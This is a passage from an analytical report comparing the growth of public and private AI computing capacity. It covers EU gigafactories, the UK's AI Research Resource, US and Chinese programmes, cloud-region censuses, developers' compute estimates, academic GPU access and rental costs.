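| Larger gigafactories | 3 | 200 | 800 | 3,000 |

The EU's contributions total €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only the €1 billion is committed, because the rest depends on an EU budget that member states have yet to adopt. The committed EU money is about 3% of the advertised €30 billion, or about 7% with matching national funds.

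All of the public money would go toward computing time, which the EU and national governments promise to buy once a site is running. Private consortia have to finance construction, so the public purchases are closer to rent than to capital expenditure. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. With only the minimum national match, public buyers would cover about a third of that cost and get a share of the computing time.

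Holland High Tech says the plan is for at least 75,000 chips at each of the four smaller sites and at least 100,000 at each of the three larger ones, or at least 600,000 in total. Stan gives a minimum of 100,000 for every site, but 75,000 fits the official rule that the smaller sites need three times as many chips as Europe's leading AI factory.

The schedule has slipped several times. The European Commission planned to open the call in the first quarter of 2026, but it opened in July, and the organisers later moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived with three weeks remaining. That means little by itself, since bidders often wait until the last few days.

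EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. This delay is more worrying than the previous one because some of the matching money was evidently not yet available. The deadline for the larger sites is now 30 December, to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The sites have 18 months from contract signature to start operating, so few are likely to open before the second half of 2028.

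### How booking dates change the EU's growth rate

The next table shows public money for the AI factories and gigafactories, in billions of euros. The first row lists each sum in the year it was announced, dating the gigafactories to the 2026 call. The second row spreads the same €12.5 billion over an assumed delivery schedule: 2026–27 for the first seven factories, 2027–28 for the other twelve, mid-2028 to 2030 for the first phase of the gigafactories, and 2031–35 for the second.

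| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Each year, 2031–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By announcement | 1.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By delivery | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

By announcement, public investment grows 2.6× a year from 2024 to 2026:

(10.0 / 1.5)^(1/2) ≈ 2.6

That nearly matches the growth rate of private capacity, and an analyst could easily take it as evidence that Europe was keeping pace. When investment is counted by delivery, it grows 1.1× a year, both over the first two years with any spending, 2026 to 2028, and from 2026 to 2035.

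The delivery schedule is a guess, but a faster one wouldn't close the gap. If governments spent all the second-phase money in 2029–31, annual investment would grow 1.5× a year to a peak of €3.5 billion in 2030 and then fall.

Even without spreading the money over time, estimated growth depends heavily on which sum the analyst counts. Growth from 2024 is 4.5× a year if the analyst counts the full advertised €30 billion in 2026, including private money, but 1.2× a year if the analyst counts only the €1 billion of committed EU money and an equal national contribution. Counting the gigafactories in 2025, when the plan first appeared, would produce a huge rise that year followed by a collapse.

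### Britain's twentyfold target

The British government fully funds the country's public programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The first stage cost £250 million and covered two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, from the technology department (DSIT), gives a higher figure of about £350 million by 2030, which may include running costs. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn originally had 1,024 Intel chips.

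According to DSIT (2026), the UK government now plans to spend over £1 billion on expanding the programme at least twentyfold by 2030, and up to £750 million on a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government puts its total commitment at over £2 billion.

The expansion target is 420 exaflops, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity*. This is probably about 106,000 H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's highest advertised 8-bit rating, which assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. The target probably uses that rating, because a twentieth of it, 21 exaflops, matches Isambard-AI only on that basis. Dividing by the H100's standard 8-bit speed instead would give about 212,000 H100-equivalents.

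When Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, the UK government promised a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity over five years. That works out to about 1.8× a year (20^(1/5)), slightly slower than the 1.9× that Pilz and colleagues found for leading public machines. Meeting the target in full and on time would therefore at most roughly continue the existing public trend.

Meeting Britain's target will also depend on cheaper chips. Nvidia's B300 cost roughly $17,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025. At that price, £1 billion would buy fewer than 80,000 H100-equivalents, with nothing left for servers, networks or buildings. Britain needs about 100,000 more, so it has a financial reason to order late.

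Adding up announcements can count one machine twice, as with the supercomputer planned for Edinburgh. The Conservative government announced it in 2023. The Labour government shelved the £800 million project in August 2024, saying that the Conservatives had set no money aside, and then promised up to £750 million for it in June 2025. Together, the two figures come to £1.55 billion for a single machine. Builders completed the frame of its building in September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). Much of the machine's work will be scientific simulation rather than AI.

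### US public research computing

The US Energy Department delivers very large machines, but often late. It announced Aurora in April 2015 for delivery in 2018, redesigned it twice and opened it to researchers in January 2025. The redesigns made Aurora several times faster than first announced. The department signed the contract for El Capitan in 2019 and expected delivery in late 2022, but the machine was fully running only about two years after that. Frontier was only a few months late. The three government-funded machines have about 146,000 AI chips in total.

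The department's newest projects would be larger and depend more on companies. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000, both at Argonne. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge, one due in 2026 and the other in 2028. The companies were to supply equipment and capital in return for a share of the computing time. The department didn't publish a full split of the costs, so the government's share of them is unknown.

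The National AI Research Resource was meant to give university researchers access to computing for AI. In January 2023, a federal task force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, mostly with machines that agencies already owned and services that companies donated. Nvidia promised $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits. Counting the recommended $2.6 billion as 2023 investment would greatly overstate public investment in the project.

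### China's state-backed computing centres

China's central programme, "East Data, West Computing", began in February 2022 and directs data centres to eight regional hubs. The National Data Administration reported that direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024 and had led to more than 200 billion yuan of investment overall. Both figures combine public and private investment, because state bodies, state-owned telecom operators and private companies all invest in the hubs. The figures also include ordinary data centres, and the administration does not report how many AI chips the hubs have.

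Project counts show a wide gap between announced and operating sites. Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025 that Chinese governments and companies had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Some of the others may have been announced too late to open by then.

In 2025, Bloomberg found plans for about three dozen data centres in western China that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips the US doesn't allow China to buy. Its reporters couldn't confirm that the developers had obtained the chips, and US officials they spoke to thought all of China had about 25,000 such chips. Other estimates of smuggling are far higher, so the number delivered is very uncertain.

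### Whether public investment is catching up

The table compares plans with deliveries. Chip types differ between programmes, so the numbers show scale only roughly.

| Programme | Period | Announced money | Public share | Chips planned | Chips delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers and AI factories | 2021–27 | €10 billion | Nearly all | About 25,000 at each of the largest sites | 30,324 by January 2026 |
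| EU gigafactories | From 2027 | €30 billion | Up to a third | 600,000 | None |
| British AI Research Resource | 2023–30 | Over £1.25 billion | All | About 106,000 H100-equivalents | About 6,500 in the first stage |
| US Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan | 2015–25 | About $1.7 billion | All | – | About 146,000 |
| US Energy Department's 2025 partnerships | From 2025 | At least $1 billion | Unpublished | Over 110,000 | Unpublished |
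| US National AI Research Resource | Six years | $2.6 billion proposed | All | No target | Mostly existing machines |
| Chinese computing hubs | 2022–24 | Over 200 billion yuan | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

EuroHPC's 27,104 incoming chips would roughly triple the network's capacity. They are much faster than most of the 30,324 chips it had, many of which have only a third to two fifths of an H100's 16-bit speed. But the EU's next exascale machine, Alice Recoque, isn't due until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

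Solstice is the strongest evidence for the claim that governments are catching up. Its 100,000 chips would equal about 250,000 H100s, nearly six times El Capitan. If it were completed two years after El Capitan, the computing power of the largest public machine would have grown 2.4× a year, not far below the 2.7× of leading private machines, but the rate would fall to 1.8× if it took three years. It is also doubtful that Solstice should count as public, because companies supply much of the capital.

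Public capacity can catch up only if it grows faster than private capacity, and most announced plans don't set that as a target. Britain's target implies growth of 1.8× a year. LUMI-AI should have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, which opened in 2022, or growth of 1.6× a year over five years.

The gigafactories are larger, but they will arrive late. With chips as fast as the B300, all seven at full size would together have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone already has almost that many, and chipmakers sold that many about every five weeks in the third quarter of 2025. Consortia will be able to buy faster chips by the time they build, but so will their private competitors. At a growth rate of 2.7× a year, private capacity increases more than sevenfold in the two years a government waits for a machine.

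Private projects also fall behind their announced schedules. Britain's biggest AI supercomputer may not have enough power until the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). This is probably the machine that Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale announced in 2025 for Loughton, near London. When OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launched the Stargate project in January 2025, they said they would start deploying $100 billion immediately. Oracle, which buys the computers for Stargate's main site, spent about a third of that on all its capital projects in the year to November 2025.

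Still, that site, in Abilene, had about a million H100-equivalents by November 2026, less than two years after the launch. EuroHPC had chosen its first seven AI factories a month before the launch but did not sign its sixth machine contract until August 2026. Delays also distort estimates of private growth less, because analysts can calculate those from chip sales, audited accounts and machines already running. A public growth rate calculated from the Sovereign AI Index would count every delayed or cancelled project as if it had been completed on the day it was announced.

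## Cloud data and evidence on who uses the compute

Counts of machines, chip sales and budgets mostly show who owns or pays for AI chips, not who uses them. Universities rent private hardware, and companies use some public machines. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes, for example, that Frontier is open to researchers from industry as well as from universities and government. Some researchers use companies' AI models without owning or renting chips. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) reports that the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department have set up partnerships that let scientists do this through their grants.

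Public bodies' use of compute can grow faster than the compute they own, because they also rent some. Suppose they own 100 units and rent 10. If the amount they own grows 1.5× and the amount they rent triples, their total use rises from 110 to 180, or 1.64×. Nobody publishes a single figure for how much compute public bodies rent. The available evidence comes from cloud providers' catalogues, estimates for a few large AI developers, and surveys of researchers.

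### Counting cloud regions

A public cloud is a computing service that any paying customer can use. The word "public" refers to the customers, and companies own the hardware. The OECD and researchers at Oxford developed a way to map where these services offer AI chips, which Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, set out. It has four steps:

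1. Choose the major cloud providers. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a set of nine that receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.
2. List each provider's cloud regions. A region is a cluster of data centres in one area, and customers choose a region when they rent.
3. Record which AI chips each region offers, using the provider's website and ordering pages.
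4. Add up the regions in each country, separating those with chips suited to training large models from those with chips better suited to running them.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins report a pilot from October 2023. They checked six providers for five Nvidia chips and left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results of a larger census from 2025.

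| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| – in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| – in China | 27 | 22 |
| – in the EU | 11 | 27 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |

These clouds have no AI chips in most countries, and the newest chips were especially concentrated. In October 2023, only nine cloud regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

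The two censuses are a poor basis for measuring change. The EU's count more than doubled, but the researchers had added three European providers to the second census. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with AI chips in 2023, but in 2025 Brazil was the only South American country with any. The regions in the other three countries had offered only the V100, a chip from 2017, so either the providers withdrew it or the researchers stopped counting it.

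The OECD has since automated the method. Its software queries the providers' systems and records chips by availability zone, a smaller unit than a region. Each zone's rating is based on the best chip offered there. This version covers seven providers and doesn't yet include Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. The OECD advises caution in comparing versions of the data.

### Why region counts cannot measure growth

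In a count of cloud regions, a region with 100 H100s and a region with 100,000 each count as one. If a provider expands a country's only region from 100 chips to 10,000, the country's capacity grows a hundredfold but its count stays at one. If a competitor then opens a region with 100 chips there, the count doubles and capacity rises by 1%.

The real counts show the same problem. The number of regions rose from 101 to 132 in about two years, or 1.14× a year, while the computing power of chips sold grew about 2.5× a year. Providers were adding most of their capacity in places that already had some.

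Better data would have to come from the cloud providers, who treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none could or would give a figure. The experts generally agreed that US regions have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so the count of regions probably understates the US lead. They also said that some regions have so few chips that only a limited number of customers can use them at once.

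The census is useful for finding out whether a researcher or agency could rent a suitable chip within the country, which matters when the law requires data to stay there. It provides little evidence about the balance between public and private compute, because it omits both government machines and private clusters such as Colossus.

### Compute used by the leading developers

Analysts can estimate compute use directly for a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its estimates include the compute each developer uses for research, training and serving customers, whether it rents the chips or gets them from its parent company.

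OpenAI's compute use is the best documented, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses. That power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 gigawatts a year later, a factor of three. OpenAI appears to have rounded both numbers to the nearest 0.1, so the true factor could be between 2.2 (0.55 / 0.25) and 4.3 (0.65 / 0.15), although the extremes are unlikely.

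To convert power to compute, Epoch AI uses 1,275 watts for an H100 and its share of the server, and adds about 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 1,454 watts. If OpenAI added only H100s in 2024, the extra 0.4 gigawatts would have powered

400,000,000 / 1,454 ≈ 275,000 chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. The same power would have run 138,000 H100s, but part of the fleet was older A100s, which do less work per watt. Adding 275,000 for 2024 gives 378,000 at the end of that year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 385,000. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore grew about 3.7× in 2024, while its power use tripled.

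Epoch AI's full model accounts for chip types in more detail. It assumes that the chips OpenAI adds match the mix Nvidia sold a few months earlier, and it includes a 10% chance that the disclosed power covers cooling, which would leave less power for the chips.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The gap is larger for the end of 2024, with 506,000 estimated from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2× in 2025 based on spending, or 4.5× based on power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them for specific dates, while annual spending has to be converted into a year-end level.

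The other developers disclose less. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5× | Disclosed power |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8× | Google's chips, assumed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× | Spending, then power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× | Meta's chips, assumed share |
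| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1× | Data centre capacity |
| Total | 1,464,000 | 6,141,000 | 4.2× | |

The 3.8× growth estimate for DeepMind is weak evidence of how fast DeepMind's compute grew, because it mostly reflects growth in Google's whole fleet. Google doesn't publish the lab's share of its chips, so Epoch AI assumes a little under half in both years. The true share in 2025 could plausibly have been anywhere from a third to two thirds.

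Anthropic's growth rate of 5.7× compares figures from two different methods. The 2024 estimate comes from reported spending, and the 2025 estimate comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The change in method doesn't necessarily make 5.7× too high, since the same change would lower OpenAI's growth from 4.5× to 3.4×.

### Why a developer's use can outgrow the world total

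A developer's compute is the world total multiplied by the developer's share, so

growth in use = growth in world total × growth in share

OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. A developer can increase its share by getting a larger fraction of new chips than it has of existing ones, or by taking over chips that someone else was using. The second leaves the world total unchanged. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in 2026, for example, it took over about 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI, equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025.

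This can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. After five years their share is

0.20 × (4 / 3)^5 ≈ 84%

Soon after that, they could not grow faster than the total. A leading developer's growth rate is therefore a poor measure of how fast private compute is growing. Comparing OpenAI's 4× with the 1.9× of leading public machines would exaggerate the gap between private and public growth, because OpenAI grew partly by taking share from other users, most of them private.

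The five developers used an estimated 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million then running. Public researchers used only a small part of the rest. Meta and Google need large numbers of chips to recommend content and advertisements, and many smaller companies train or run their own models.

### What academic researchers can use

The longest record of academic compute use is indirect, based on who produced large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and defined a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced 81% of them.

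These percentages cover only who trained large models, so academic compute could still have grown throughout the period. Some academics avoided large models for other reasons, such as a lack of engineers or an interest in different problems. But hardware was clearly part of the explanation. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams.

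The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Although it was trained on large public supercomputers at Oak Ridge, it used less than 1% of the compute that went into the largest industry model.

More recent evidence suggests that most academics work with very few chips. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed academics about their available hardware in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey, probably the same one, in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

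*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs, in papers published from 2022 to 2024 about large general-purpose models. Most projects used between one and eight, with little change over the three years, so any growth in compute per project must have come mainly from faster chips. Only about 17% of papers gave the number of GPUs, so the data are patchy. Where the team could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% said fewer.

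Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry papers in the number of GPUs used. An older survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found few differences in compute use. Those results are consistent with a large gap between the sectors in total compute, because a few projects use most of it. In the papers Hao and colleagues studied, the mean was 46 GPUs, more than eleven times the median. Companies also don't publish much of their largest work, so a survey of typical papers or researchers would miss it.

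University machines add to the compute available to researchers, but researchers share the GPUs. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users across the institutions it covers, or about one for every three users, and some of these GPUs are old V100s.

In the United States, researchers can also apply for time on national machines. According to Allen and Taufer, the National AI Research Resource pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Across the national machines, the most research-intensive universities accounted for 71% of users and about three quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023, so a total for academic use is a poor measure of access at smaller universities.

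Unlike most sources, Shu and colleagues give a separate growth rate for universities. They estimate that US computing capacity grew annually by 18% at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. The order is plausible, but the rates are less reliable than those of Pilz and colleagues because Shu and colleagues mix 64-bit benchmark results with ratings for AI work. They also list Frontera, a machine at the University of Texas, under universities, although their definition of the national sector includes centres funded by the National Science Foundation.

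Shu and colleagues leave out cloud credits and short-term cloud rentals. If universities responded to slow growth in on-campus compute by renting, these figures wouldn't show it.

### Whether renting could close the gap

The amount of compute a public budget could rent depends heavily on the price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that the price of a one-year H100 rental had risen 40%, and Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* puts the new price at about $2.35 an hour. At that rate, renting one H100 for a year costs about $20,600.

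Small buyers can pay far more for compute than large AI developers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated in October 2026) lists Amazon's price for reserved blocks of time as $5.97 per H100-hour, while Epoch AI uses a price of about $1.30 for three-year contracts in August 2025.

In March 2026, the US Energy Department offered $293 million for research on AI in science. The table shows how many H100s researchers could rent for a year if they spent all of that money on chips.

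| Price per H100-hour | H100s for one year |
|---|---|
| $1.30, long contract in 2025 | 26,000 |
| $2.35, one-year contract in 2026 | 14,000 |
| $5.97, Amazon's listed price | 5,600 |

At the middle price, the whole budget would pay for a year's rental of capacity equal to about a third of El Capitan's, or 1% of Colossus 2's. Cloud credits add little. Microsoft's $20 million of credits for the National AI Research Resource pilot would pay for about 330 H100s for a year, at the $6.98 an hour that IntuitionLabs gives for an H100 on Microsoft's cloud.

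To close the gap in growth rates, public bodies would need a rental budget that grows very quickly. Suppose they own 100,000 H100-equivalents and that stock grows 1.9× a year. If they want the capacity they use to grow 2.7× a year, the rate for leading private machines, they would have to rent the difference. The last column assumes that each dollar rents 45% more compute every year after the first.

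| Year | Owned | Target | To rent | Cost at $2.35 an hour | Cost with falling prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190,000 | 270,000 | 80,000 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2 | 361,000 | 729,000 | 368,000 | $7.6 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 3 | 686,000 | 1,968,000 | 1,282,000 | $26 billion | $13 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford the first year, which would cost about one and a half times the annual budget of the US Energy Department's open-science computing programme. By the third year, the cost would be more than eleven times that budget, even with falling prices.

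Cloud prices can also rise. After a 40% increase, a fixed cloud grant buys 29% less compute, while a laboratory that owns its machine loses none. The trend also depends on which chips the analyst tracks. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median posted price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Neither figure cleanly measures the price of compute, because the mix of listings changes from month to month and the newer chips are faster.

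Renting is better suited to short projects than to permanent capacity. Renting an H100 for two years at $2.35 an hour costs about $41,000, close to the roughly $43,000 it would cost to buy the chip with its share of servers and networking. An owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and a building, but can keep using the chip for several more years.

Public bodies may rent compute that ownership data miss, but they are unlikely to rent enough to bring their share of the world's AI compute to 10%. Machine counts and sales data suggest that they owned about 1–2% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025. To use 10%, they would have had to rent about 1.7 million more, which would have cost $19 billion a year even at $1.30 an hour each. That is over three times the value of all the US federal AI awards that Stanford HAI found for 2024. The survey evidence makes renting on this scale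 especially unlikely at universities.

### Uses that the data miss

Government agencies' use of AI compute is harder to measure than universities'. A contract with Amazon or Microsoft may cover storage, email and AI for a single price, so an analyst who knows that an agency spent $100 million on cloud services can't tell whether it rented thousands of H100s or none.

New contract terms also make it harder to classify compute as public or private. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many governments now demand full operational control over the clouds they use, and some want majority local ownership. A company could own every chip in such a cloud while the government decides who uses it.

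The available data cover almost no classified work. Outsiders don't know how much compute US intelligence agencies use on Microsoft's isolated AI system or how quickly that use is growing. For classified work on government machines, outsiders may know who owns the machines but not how much AI work runs on them.

Idle capacity affects every estimate of use, including Epoch AI's, which cover the chips available to each developer but not the hours those chips run. Suppose a company keeps 100,000 chips busy half the time and a laboratory keeps 10,000 busy 90% of the time. The company has ten times the capacity but does only 5.6 times the work. If the company then keeps its chips busy 75% of the time, its use of compute grows 1.5× with no new chips.
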